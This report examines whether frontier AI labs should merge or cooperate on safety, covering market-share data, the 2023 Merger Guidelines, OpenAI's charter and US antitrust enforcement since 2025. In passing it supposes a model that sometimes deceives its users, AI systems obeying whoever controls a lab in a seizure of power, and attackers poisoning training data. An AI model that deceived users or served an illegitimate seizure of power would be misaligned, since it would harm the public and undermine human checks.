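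Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small compared with demand, but this argument has held up less well. They compared a speculative $1 billion cost for training GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. 岳 reports that Menlo Ventures now estimates the industry spends $102.5 billion a year on developing models, or about one dollar for every $1.70 that businesses spend on AI. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because Menlo counts all development work and leaves out consumer subscriptions. Still, a company probably needs far more than $1 billion to reach the frontier.

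Elon Musk's SpaceXAI may be breaking into the market. The share of Ramp's customers that pay SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3 percent, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that forces OpenAI and Anthropic to cut prices. But he also says the company has an "immense compute advantage". Its success shows that a very well-equipped rival can enter, which Vipra and Korinek did not deny.

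The claim about user data has the best support. Some antimonopoly scholars, notably Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, argue that a popular model collects more conversations, improves by training on them and so attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib answer that these conversations contribute little because labs now make most of their progress through reinforcement learning. Engineers build virtual environments of problems with checkable answers, the model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers.

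Anthropic leads OpenAI in API spending even though only 6 percent of US adults use its chatbot, which suggests that those conversations aren't decisive. This fits the view of Vipra and Korinek, who had already called such network effects "relatively minor". Business data may still give a subtler advantage. A lab whose agents do much of the world's paid programming can see where they fail, and could train on those failures if its customers allowed it.

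The labs also sell somewhat different products, which makes a single winner less likely. In October, 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI, with 44.8 percent paying Anthropic and 40.6 percent paying OpenAI. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, or about half of the businesses that paid for any AI.

On this evidence, frontier AI is an oligopoly in which no company's lead is secure. One lab might well serve everyone more cheaply, but demand has grown fast enough to pay for several. Google's share of API spending fell from 21 to 9 percent in a year despite its money, data and chips. Vipra and Korinek argued that even a small lead could still become permanent if models learn to improve themselves, because the leader's progress would keep accelerating.

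Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about market power for now, since they think temporary profits reward the labs for innovating. A neo-Brandeisian would reply that they are judging the industry only by prices and progress. In one of their own scenarios, four AI companies automate about 6 percent of the world economy by 2045. Competition keeps each company's profit margin near 1 percent, so none has market power in the economist's sense. Yet Goldstein and Salib describe the companies as "immensely powerful", and Khan and Wu want the law to disperse that kind of power.

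### Does rivalry make labs careless?

Suppose a lab finds that its new model sometimes deceives its users, and that fixing the problem would take three months. If its competitors are one month behind, waiting means losing customers to models that may be no safer. The lab alone bears that loss, and the public gains little from the delay. A lab without close rivals would lose much less by waiting.

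Vipra and Korinek argue that competition can lead developers to skimp on safety research and rush out dangerous capabilities. In that situation, they write, monopoly by a responsible developer would be preferable to "breakneck competition". A few labs would also be easier for officials to monitor. Google showed signs of competitive pressure after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when it ended its long-standing practice of publishing its AI research freely and began holding papers back until it had turned the work into products.

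The same paper gives reasons to expect the opposite. A monopolist earns larger profits and can press its suppliers for cheaper chips, so it might reach dangerous abilities sooner than many poorer rivals would. It can also lobby more effectively against rules meant to restrain it. The case for a responsible monopolist also depends on its staying responsible, and Vipra and Korinek note that investors such as Microsoft and Google could weaken a lab's commitment to safety even if its founders were sincere.

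They reason from incentives and do not measure how much rivalry has reduced precautions. Their argument also depends less on the number of labs than on how closely matched the labs are. Two equal labs may race harder than one leader with nine distant followers. Merging four frontier labs into two could therefore leave the pressure to race as strong as before, with two fewer independent developers.

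A safety agreement could relieve the pressure without a merger, and Vipra and Korinek suggest that competition authorities explain which agreements they would permit. They also warn that labs evaluating each other's models might quietly agree to be lenient.

### The danger of control by a few

People who want to disperse power worry that even a careful monopolist would have too much of it. Anyone trying to seize a country has needed the help of many soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse. Their refusal would matter less if AI systems could do those jobs and obeyed whoever controlled the lab. Those attempting this could be the lab's executives or politicians who had taken it over. If several independent labs had equally capable systems, the other labs could expose the attempt or help people resist it.

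Lesser abuses are possible with existing models. A provider can cut off any customer, and Vipra and Korinek expect it to be tempted when the customer is also a competitor. If thousands of businesses had built their products on one model, its owner would have great influence over them just by threatening to cut them off. Customers who can easily switch models are much less vulnerable to such threats.

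This is a strong argument against having only one lab, but a weaker one for having many. A second and third independent lab give customers alternatives and the public a source able to contradict the first, but a tenth adds less. Having more labs also doesn't help much against a government that can command all the labs in its territory, or an investor with stakes in several of them.

Relying on a single supplier also creates a single point of failure. Vipra and Korinek warn that products built on a faulty model inherit its errors, and that an attacker who tampers with the training data could reach all of them. Having several suppliers limits the damage if customers can switch quickly. The many Ramp customers that pay both OpenAI and Anthropic are partly protected, although a failure at a cloud company that serves both labs could still affect them. Fewer companies have control over an open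 model. Only 10 percent of AI developers in the Menlo survey train models further for their own use, and 91 percent of those rely on an outside partner, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

### Illustration: three labs or ten

If each developer independently had a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of causing a disaster over some period, the chance that n developers all avoided one would be 0.99ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster would therefore be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which rises with the number of developers.

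| Developers | Chance of a disaster if each has a 1% chance | Chance each could have if the total must stay at about 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.3% |

For ten developers to be no more dangerous together than the three, each would have to be more than three times as safe. If rivalry made them careless and doubled each one's risk to 2 percent, the total risk for ten would rise to about 18 percent. This is the strongest argument for concentration, and it requires little trust in the remaining labs.

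But the labs' failures would probably not be independent. They use similar training methods and the same kinds of chips, and followers often train on the leaders' outputs. If half of each lab's 1 percent risk came from a flaw they all shared, the total risk would be about 2 percent for three labs and 5.4 percent for ten. If all of it came from that flaw, the total would be 1 percent for any number of labs. When failures are correlated, each extra lab adds less risk but is also less useful as a backup, because the labs' systems would tend to fail together.

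The calculation also assumes that each lab's danger is fixed, but other labs might reduce it. Rivals employ people who can understand a competitor's model, find its weaknesses and publish them. Engineers who object to a reckless decision can leave for another lab. These benefits are real, but they would have to reduce each lab's danger by about 70 percent for ten labs to be no more dangerous than three, and Vipra and Korinek give no reason to expect an effect that large.

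This calculation leaves out deliberate abuse. In this example, going from ten labs to three lowers the chance of an accident by about 6.6 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the same change would raise the chance of an equally terrible seizure of power by more than that should prefer ten labs. Nobody can estimate either number well, so the choice between three and ten depends mostly on whether one fears accidents or seizures of power more. Having only one lab is harder to defend, because it lowers the chance of an accident by just two more points and removes every independent check.

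Finally, governments may not be able to choose how many frontier companies there are. If Goldstein and Salib are right about copying, a merger of frontier labs would reduce the number of companies able to build a given dangerous model only for some months, until followers caught up. That delay could be valuable if someone used it to prepare defences. If Vipra and Korinek are right about the barriers at the frontier, both the reduction and the merged company's power could last for years.

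## How would the 2023 Merger Guidelines judge a merger of AI labs defended on safety?

Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the FTC and the Justice Department would presume almost any merger between leading AI labs to be illegal. The labs might defend the deal as a way to end their race, but they could rarely use safety to rebut that presumption. The agencies issued the guidelines on December 18, 2023, under Khan and Kanter, to explain how they decide which mergers violate section 7 of the Clayton Act. Judges don't have to follow the guidelines, but they have often found earlier versions persuasive.

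### The test for concentration

The agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000 (100²), and a market with ten equal-sized firms has an HHI of 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with 40 percent of the market adds sixteen times as much to the index as a firm with 10 percent.

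The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and at least one of these is true:

- the HHI after the merger is above 1,800
- the merged firm has more than 30 percent of the market

The first test is stricter than the 2010 test it replaced, which required an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). *Considering Judicial Treatment Of The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) traces the lower figures to the 1992 guidelines, so Khan and Kanter were restoring an old rule. The 30 percent test comes from the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Philadelphia National Bank* and resembles the presumption that Brandeis supported in 1912.

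Suppose six labs have 30, 25, 20, 10, 8 and 7 percent of a market (these shares are invented). The HHI is 900 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 64 + 49 = 2,138, which is already above 1,800. When labs with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount.

| Shares of the merging labs | Combined share | Rise in HHI | HHI afterwards | Presumed illegal in 2010? | Presumed illegal since 2023? |
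|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 25 | 55 | 1,500 | 3,638 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 and 10 | 30 | 400 | 2,538 | Yes | Yes |
| 25 and 7 | 32 | 350 | 2,488 | No | Yes |
| 8 and 7 | 15 | 112 | 2,250 | No | Yes |

The presumption in the 2023 Guidelines covers all fifteen possible mergers between two labs in this market. The 2010 Guidelines' presumption would not have covered six of them.

For the two smallest labs, this result is somewhat at odds with the school's sympathy for small firms. Together they would still be smaller than any of the three leaders, and merging might help them keep up. The collaboration guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024 would have protected most joint projects between the two labs. A neo-Brandeisian can defend treating mergers more strictly, since a merger permanently removes an independent company and a joint project does not. But with the collaboration guidelines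 withdrawn, small labs that are clearly warned against merging also lack clear permission to cooperate.

These calculations depend on which products belong to the market. Enforcers ask whether a single company that owned every product in the proposed market could profitably raise prices, or worsen its terms, by a small but significant amount. If customers would respond by switching to open-weight models, those models belong in the market too, and the closed labs' shares fall. Anthropic has 55 percent of API spending on the 2026 figures, so buying a lab with 1 percent would trigger the presumption (2 × 55 × 1 = 110).

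### Head-to-head competition

The agencies can also challenge a merger without relying on market shares, by showing that the two companies compete directly. They might use internal documents in which each lab reacts to the other's prices or release dates. A safety defence would also give them strong evidence, because labs that want to merge in order to stop racing have to admit that they are racing each other.

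The FTC won a case on this basis in January 2026. Edwards Lifesciences wanted to buy JenaValve, and both were developing valves to treat a leaking aortic valve without open-heart surgery. No such device had US commercial approval. A&O Shearman's *Federal District Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking Pre-Commercial Heart Valve Acquisition* explains that the court relied on the 2023 Guidelines and on appeals court decisions to protect competition in research and development. It did not use the presumption based on market shares. As Arnold & Porter (2026) note, the FTC's evidence of direct competition between the two companies was enough.

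A court could reason the same way about two labs training models that they have not yet released. According to Law360, the court in the heart valve case counted speed to market among the benefits of competition, whereas the labs would argue that speed is the danger. They could fairly point out that a heart valve cannot go on general sale until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, while no federal agency has to approve an AI model. But the court also counted clinical testing as something the companies competed on, and labs compete to some extent on how well they test their models.

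Edwards and JenaValve argued that their merger was good for American patients. Judge Rudolph Contreras disagreed and thought there was little risk that JenaValve would fail to get its device approved on its own, according to Brown (2026), in *Edwards-JenaValve injunction would serve public interest most, US judge says*. Similarly, two labs would have to show that they could not make their models safe while independent.

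### Other objections to a merger of labs

A merger can also be illegal because it makes coordination easier for the remaining companies. Enforcers look for high concentration, earlier attempts to coordinate, and the loss of a "maverick", a company that disrupts the others by, for example, cutting prices. Some safety advocates might want a merger because four labs could agree on a pause more easily than six. The agencies treat easier coordination as a harm, and if the labs had already tried a joint slowdown, enforcers could cite it against them.

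Mergers between companies at different stages of production raise a separate concern about access to inputs. FTC staff had already feared that cloud companies would favour the labs they invested in, and a cloud company that bought a lab outright would have even more reason to do so. Enforcers ask whether the merged company would be able to favour its own lab and whether it would gain by doing so. The company might also learn rival labs' plans from the computing power they ordered.

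The agencies also revived entrenchment, a theory they had abandoned decades ago. Under it, a dominant company may not use a merger to protect or extend its position, even if the two companies do not yet compete. For example, a company that dominates office software could violate the rule by buying a lab whose AI agents might one day make that software unnecessary. Enforcers may also examine a series of acquisitions together, so a leading lab that bought several small safety start-ups could not insist that they judge each deal alone.

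Merging labs would stop competing for staff. Few companies train frontier models, so a merger could hold down researchers' pay, and those who objected to a lab's conduct would have one fewer alternative employer. The Guidelines explicitly cover lost competition for workers, and enforcers will not excuse it on the grounds that customers benefit. Courts have so far been cautious about such claims. In December 2024 a federal judge in Oregon stopped the supermarket chain Kroger from buying Albertsons because of the likely harm to shoppers. Quillian and Nabili report that the judge found the theory of harm to workers "compelling and logical" but the FTC's evidence for it insufficient.

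Minority stakes can harm competition in similar ways. The Guidelines cover stakes that let an investor influence a competitor, give it access to the competitor's confidential information or weaken its incentive to compete, so they could apply to Google's stake in Anthropic. A safety-minded investor might want a seat on a lab's board to stop reckless releases, but that seat would also let it see the lab's product plans.

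### Rebutting the case with safety

The merging companies can rebut the agencies' case, for example by arguing that one of them would otherwise fail. They need evidence that the company is probably about to collapse, that reorganising it would be unlikely to save it, and that it tried in good faith to find a buyer who would do less damage to competition. Labs that lose money but can still attract investors would not qualify.

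The failing-firm defence might not help safety even when a lab is really failing. Suppose a careful lab ran out of money and wanted to sell itself to an equally careful market leader. If a reckless newcomer offered more than the liquidation value of the assets, the agencies would count that offer as a reasonable alternative. They would compare the buyers' effects on competition, and the newcomer's carelessness would not disqualify it.

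Alternatively, the labs could argue that new competitors would soon replace the one that disappeared. The agencies accept this defence if entry would be quick, likely and large enough to restore the lost competition. Goldstein and Salib's evidence that followers easily copy the leaders would support it. But the defence undermines the safety argument, because entry on that scale would also restart the race that the merger was meant to slow.

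Labs would therefore have to rely mainly on efficiencies, the agencies' name for the benefits of combining two businesses. A benefit counts only if the companies could not get it in a less harmful way, such as by contract. Labs can share testing methods or license a safeguard without merging. They could truthfully say that a joint slowdown is harder to arrange by contract, since it might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. But that argument would rely on the firm exemption that Paul criticises, which lets one company do what separate companies may not.

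The companies must also verify the benefit with evidence that does not depend on their own predictions. Although a lab can measure how often a model reveals private records, it can't reliably measure how much a merger would lower the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Finally, the benefit must promptly prevent the loss of competition in the market where the merger threatens it. The economists Asker, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) emphasize this condition in *Procompetitive Effects of Mergers in the 2023 Merger Guidelines*. A lower risk of an AI-assisted epidemic would not meet it, because it would mostly benefit people outside that market. The agencies also don't count benefits that come from treating customers worse. If the merged lab made the public safer by releasing models later, that benefit would come from giving customers less.

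### *Philadelphia National Bank* and the public interest

In 1963, the Supreme Court considered a public-benefits defence of a merger between Philadelphia National Bank and Girard, the second and third largest commercial banks in their area. Together they would have had at least 30 percent of the area's commercial banking business. The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, had approved the merger. The banks argued that they needed to be larger to compete with New York banks for very big loans, and that a larger bank would help Philadelphia's economy.

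The Court rejected both arguments. It held that more competition for large loans elsewhere could not justify less competition in Philadelphia, because every company in an industry could then keep merging until it was as large as the leader. It answered the second argument in the passage that Kanter later relied on, holding that judges may not save an anticompetitive merger by weighing its social and economic benefits. American labs that defended a merger as a way to keep up with a Chinese competitor, or to protect humanity, would be making much the same arguments as the banks.

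Labs could reply that the decision is old and that judges have become more willing to consider a merger's benefits. When a federal appeals court blocked the merger of the health insurers Anthem and Cigna in 2017, Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, partly because he thought the law had moved on from the strict merger cases of the 1960s. But Kavanaugh was defending lower costs for the insurers' own customers, which fit into merger law much more easily than a benefit to the world at large.

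Congress can change the rule, as it did for banks in 1966 in response to the Philadelphia case. Regulators may now approve a bank merger that harms competition if its benefits to the community clearly outweigh that harm, but no similar statute covers AI labs.

### A version of the defence that might succeed

The labs would have a better chance if they presented safety as product quality. Suppose the lab with 8 percent of the market has a capable model that sometimes leaks medical records, and the lab with 7 percent has a way to prevent leaks but a weaker model. Neither model suits hospitals, but the merged lab could offer them one that is both capable and secure, and could take business from the three leaders.

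To prove this, the labs would need independent tests of the leak rate before and after applying the safeguard to the stronger model. They would have to explain why a licence would not work, perhaps because the safeguard requires repeated changes during training and neither lab would show a competitor its training methods. They would also need evidence that hospitals choose suppliers partly by leak rate, and that the improved model would be ready soon. Documents written before anyone proposed the merger would be more convincing than the executives' testimony.

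The two largest labs would struggle to make the same argument. Their merger would give one company 55 percent of the market, and they would have to show that a better safeguard left competition as strong as before. The agencies rule out the defence for a merger that would create a monopoly, unless the benefits would prevent the monopoly.

Dangers to outsiders could count for more if businesses had to pay for the damage done by the AI models they used. Customers would then want models less likely to injure other people, so this kind of safety would become part of the quality they were buying. Legislators would probably have to impose that liability first.

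The labs could also change the deal. In November 2025 the FTC failed to stop the private equity firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, after the companies had offered to sell part of the business. Paul, Weiss report that the court also measured market shares by new business won, and that by this measure the revised deal no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The two smallest labs in the example could try the same approach. If the lab with 7 percent of the market first sold a business with a 1 percent share to a newcomer, the HHI would rise by 84 points and the presumption would not apply. If the largest lab bought that business instead, the HHI would rise by 144 points.

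A promise to behave carefully after the merger would be less useful. Among the merger remedies of 2025 and early 2026, White & Case's *Merger enforcement by the numbers* (2026) counts eleven that were structural, which usually means selling a business, and only one that was purely behavioural.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its charter, OpenAI promises to help a safer project that is close to artificial general intelligence, and keeping that promise could lead to something like a merger. OpenAI suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements".

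Section 7 covers acquisitions, so a lab can shut down without violating it. In the example, if the lab with 30 percent closed and its customers moved to the other labs in proportion to their size, the HHI would rise from 2,138 to about 2,527. Assistance is legally riskier because if OpenAI gave the other lab its model weights, its chips or an exclusive licence, enforcers could treat the transfer as an acquisition of assets. If the lab with 30 percent handed its whole business to the one with 10 percent, the HHI would rise by 600 and the recipient would have 40 percent of the market. Lending a few alignment researchers would carry much less legal risk.

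A neo-Brandeisian would find OpenAI's promise hard to accept because of its timing. OpenAI would be helping a lab that was already likely to succeed, just before that lab became extraordinarily powerful, and enforcers could object that this entrenched the leader. Safety advocates would reply that a close race is most dangerous at the end, when no one has time to test. Both concerns are reasonable, and the charter reflects both, since it also includes a promise to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But the charter has no rule about who would control the project that OpenAI assisted.

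The promise to step aside in OpenAI's charter may be losing force. According to the website index.vn, the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 did not mention stepping aside, although the charter was still on OpenAI's website afterwards.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Large technology companies can get much of what a merger offers without buying another company. In a deal known as a reverse acqui-hire, they hire a start-up's leaders and many of its engineers, and pay to license its technology. In 2024 Microsoft paid Inflection AI $620 million for a licence and $30 million for agreeing not to sue over the hiring, according to American Action Forum. That June, Amazon hired the founders of Adept AI and about two-thirds of its employees.

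Some later deals were larger or included an ownership stake. In June 2025 Meta hired the chief executive of Scale AI and bought a large minority stake in the company (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). In December Nvidia announced a $17 billion deal for a "non-exclusive license" to the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross.

Companies have to report large acquisitions to the agencies before completing them, but they don't normally have to report hiring people or taking a non-exclusive licence. Section 7 can still apply to a deal the companies didn't have to report. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) warns that enforcers might investigate whether the companies should have reported such a deal, or whether it eliminated or marginalised a young competitor. In 2024, Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring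 of the Inflection team as a merger, though it allowed the deal.

Market shares would do little to help enforcers challenge many of these deals, because a start-up may have few sales. Enforcers could argue instead that a deal entrenched a dominant company, was part of a series of acquisitions, or reduced competition for engineers. In January 2026 Ferguson said that the FTC was starting to check whether companies were using such deals to "get around" merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators, urged both agencies to review the deals as they would any merger.

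The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its licensing deal with the AI startup Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia replied that the deal showed how the American system rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers.

A lab that hires a competitor's best alignment researchers without buying the company might defend the deal by saying it makes the lab's own models safer. This defence is more plausible than it would be for a full merger, because the competitor still exists and can license its technology to others. But the competitor has lost the people who maintained its safeguards, so its customers may end up with a less safe product.

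### How much weight the Guidelines carry

Judges have accepted the older ideas in the Guidelines but have rarely had to consider the new ones. Quillian and Nabili found that, by October 2025, courts had cited the Guidelines almost entirely for principles that also appeared in earlier versions. A New York court used the 1,800 threshold in 2024 when it stopped Tapestry, the owner of Coach, from buying a competing handbag company. But that merger would have raised the HHI by 1,499 points to 3,646, so it also exceeded the 2010 thresholds. The agencies had not yet fully litigated a merger that exceeded only the 2023 thresholds, as a merger of the two smallest labs in the example would.

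The GTCR ruling suggests how labs might challenge the presumption. Baker Botts' *GTCR/Surmodics Win on Divestiture, Share Analysis and Captive Capacity* advises companies that they can contest shares based on past revenue if those shares misrepresent future competition. Labs would have a good argument for this, since Google's share of API spending fell by more than half in a year. The argument would help them only if future competition looked stronger than the old shares implied. Even then, defeating the presumption might not be enough, because the FTC won the Edwards case without it.

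On February 18, 2025, Ferguson at the FTC and Omeed Assefi at the Antitrust Division announced that they would keep the Guidelines, which many people had expected the Trump administration to discard. Reed Smith reports that both men called the document "not perfect" and promised that any revision would be careful and open. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* objected that the agencies had abandoned the consumer welfare standard for an outdated reliance on market shares. The objection overstates the change, because enforcers had used the same HHI thresholds for years before 2010 and companies can still rebut the presumption. The critics have a better case against the 30 percent test, because the agencies now apply it to any HHI increase above 100 points, while the Philadelphia merger would have raised the HHI by roughly 600.

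In January 2026, FTC lawyer Michael Franchak said the Guidelines were helping the agency assess AI mergers in a volatile industry, according to Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* still lists them as the agencies' guidance. The FTC could once also try merger cases before its own administrative judges, but Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports that it now challenges mergers only in federal court. To stop two small labs from merging, it would therefore have to persuade a federal judge that a rise of 112 points was enough.

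## What has happened to this approach at US enforcers since 2025?

Neo-Brandeisians lost control of the federal antitrust agencies when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His officials kept the 2023 Merger Guidelines and the main lawsuits against large technology companies, but they settled more mergers and dropped several Biden administration policies. Trump also gained direct control of the FTC, so the president's view of the AI labs now matters more than it did under Khan.

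### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress gave the FTC five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes their letters, which called their service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities" and did not accuse them of misconduct. Both sued, though Bedoya later withdrew to look for other work.

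The Supreme Court had upheld this limit in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about an earlier FTC commissioner. A district court relied on that precedent to reinstate Slaughter, but the Supreme Court suspended the order and took the case. On June 29, 2026, it ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, who must therefore be able to remove any officer who uses it. The Court's reasoning was that the FTC uses this power when it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house or sues in federal court.

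Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, wrote that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and practice. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. In a separate case the same day, the Court had let Congress keep protecting the Fed's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

Brandeis took Sotomayor's side of this argument in 1926, when he dissented from a Supreme Court decision that let the president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. He wrote that the separation of powers was meant "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power."

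After *Slaughter*, a president could dismiss any FTC commissioner who refused to follow orders. A president who wanted the labs to slow down could therefore tell the FTC to leave their agreement alone, and one who disliked the agreement or the labs could demand a lawsuit. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson accepts this arrangement. He told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the president "sets the policy agenda" and that a future Democratic president could fire him too.

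Presidents already chose the chair, and the commission usually followed the president's party, so the ruling changes less than it might seem to. Khan's agenda, for example, was largely Biden's. The ruling matters most when commissioners from the president's own party disagree with him. The FTC has also lost its internal critics. In June 2026 its only members were two Republicans, Ferguson and Mark Meador. Under Khan, Ferguson and Holyoak had published detailed objections to the AI partnerships report, but no Democrat was left to publish objections to a decision about the labs.

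Congress could respond by requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts, though the Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow agencies down or stop them from acting at all. The ruling also complicates any plan to have a public body supervise safety agreements. If Congress created an AI commission with power to approve or punish what labs do, the president could probably dismiss its members at will, since a new agency could hardly claim a historical tradition like the Federal Reserve's.

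### Changes of leadership and staff

The Antitrust Division never had the FTC's formal independence, since its head works under the attorney general. Trump's first choice for the post, Gail Slater, still encouraged the antimonopoly movement. She had the support of Republican populists who distrust large companies, and the Senate confirmed her in March 2025 by 78 votes to 19.

Slater soon fell out with her superiors over settlements. The Division had sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment, for $14 billion. In June 2025 the department settled and allowed the purchase. The Capitol Forum's *Stanley Woodward Included in Second Batch of Trump Nominees* (2025) reports criticism of Woodward, a senior department official, for his part in that settlement. In July the department fired two of Slater's deputies, and one of them, Roger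 Alford, publicly blamed lobbyists.

The next dispute concerned Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. The Division was weeks away from a monopoly trial when Slater left on February 12, 2026. Proskauer's *Exit, Stage Antitrust* (2026) says her exit was widely reported to have been forced. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites the outlet's earlier reporting that lobbyists had bypassed her team to press for a settlement. Officials gave other reasons for her removal. One anonymous source called it an "affordability" measure and complained about a trip to Paris, which Semafor found was for an OECD conference. The department settled with Live Nation in March.

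Omeed Assefi then ran the Division as acting head until June. Woodward, by then the department's third-ranking official, took over without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Trump chose Adam Candeub, general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for the permanent job. Godoy (2026) reported in *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head* that Ferguson and the White House counsel had joined Trump's meeting with Candeub about the job.

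The FTC lost staff as well as commissioners. Ferguson told MLex that about 20 percent of the workforce had left by the end of 2025 through firings, resignations and buyouts, but that the pace of work had not slowed. He said job postings drew hundreds of applicants, and that he had let the economics bureau hire ahead of expected departures. In a survey by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, just over half of the FTC employees who responded felt less engaged than the year before. Lawyers who have taken a monopoly case through trial are hard to replace with new recruits, and an investigation of AI labs would need such lawyers.

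### Policies that ended

| Date | What ended | Who ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's executive order on AI | Trump | The FTC's own legal powers |
| August 2025 | Biden's 2021 executive order on competition | Trump | The antitrust statutes |
| September 2025 | The FTC's defence of its ban on non-compete clauses | The FTC | Cases against individual employers |
| December 2025 | The FTC's order against Rytr | The FTC | Cases about false claims for AI products |
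| February 2026 | The expanded merger notification form | A federal court in Texas | The older form |

The competition order, which Wu helped write, had asked agencies across the government to promote competition in their own fields. Revoking it ended the closest thing the movement had to a government-wide programme, but did not reduce the powers of the FTC or the Justice Department.

The FTC's non-compete rule would have cancelled most contract terms that stop workers from joining a competitor. A judge blocked it in 2024 before it took effect, and the FTC later abandoned its appeal. AI researchers in California can still leave a reckless lab for a rival, because state law already voids such terms.

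The Rytr decision is more relevant to dangerous AI. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told the FTC to review Khan-era investigations and orders that might burden innovation. The commission then reopened the case about Rytr's review-writing tool and cancelled the order. In August 2026 Ferguson said the FTC no longer pursued AI products merely because they had a "potentially illegal" use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). That earlier theory of liability was probably the closest the FTC came to holding a developer responsible for what other people might do with its model. Ferguson's objection is reasonable, since almost any general-purpose tool has illegal uses. But the commission could have kept a narrower version for developers who know that people are using their product to cause serious harm.

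The ruling against the merger form was a defeat for the new leadership too. The form required companies to submit many more documents before a large deal, and Ferguson had voted for it in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued, and the Texas court ruled that the FTC had exceeded its authority and not justified the new requirements. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, and that by March companies were filing on the form used before 2025. The agencies are considering a new rule to restore some of the dropped questions.

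Mergers have become easier in other ways. In 2025 the agencies resumed letting harmless deals close before the usual 30-day wait ended, which Biden's officials had stopped doing. *After DOJ antitrust firing, Trump's Washington is wide open for mergers* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that merger investigations neared a record low in 2025. Sixteen companies' deals received significant scrutiny, and the government settled with half of those companies, whereas Khan and Kanter had mostly preferred to sue. In February 2026 the Justice Department unconditionally cleared the merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest suppliers of stock photographs, although Britain made them sell a business. Goodwin attributes the American decision partly to competition from AI image generators.

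The return of settlements might matter more than the shorter form to labs that wanted to merge. When Boeing bought the parts maker Spirit AeroSystems, the companies sold some operations and promised to keep supplying Boeing's rivals. Khan's officials distrusted such promises. Labs could now at least offer one about safety, though the agencies would still expect it to address the loss of competition.

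### What officials have said about AI

The administration's early statements mostly warned against doing too much. In Seoul in September 2025, an FTC official urged enforcers to apply the lessons of overregulation to AI (FTC, 2025). On March 26, 2026, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, told an antitrust conference that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now". His reasons were that the country had at least five frontier labs and that they overtook one another on some test every week (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026).

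Baasch's argument is a good reason not to break up the labs, but it doesn't support letting them cooperate. If the market's benefit is that labs frequently overtake one another, a coordinated slowdown would remove it. Safety advocates would answer that the overtaking makes labs hurry.

Assefi addressed cooperation among AI companies on April 16, after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. He would not discuss that case, but said his staff talked "every single day" about how to keep American AI strong without letting companies break the rules on sharing information and collaborating. He also told Semafor that he was open to "creative solutions". A lab's lawyer could take these remarks as an invitation to consult enforcers before cooperating with other labs, but not as permission to cooperate.

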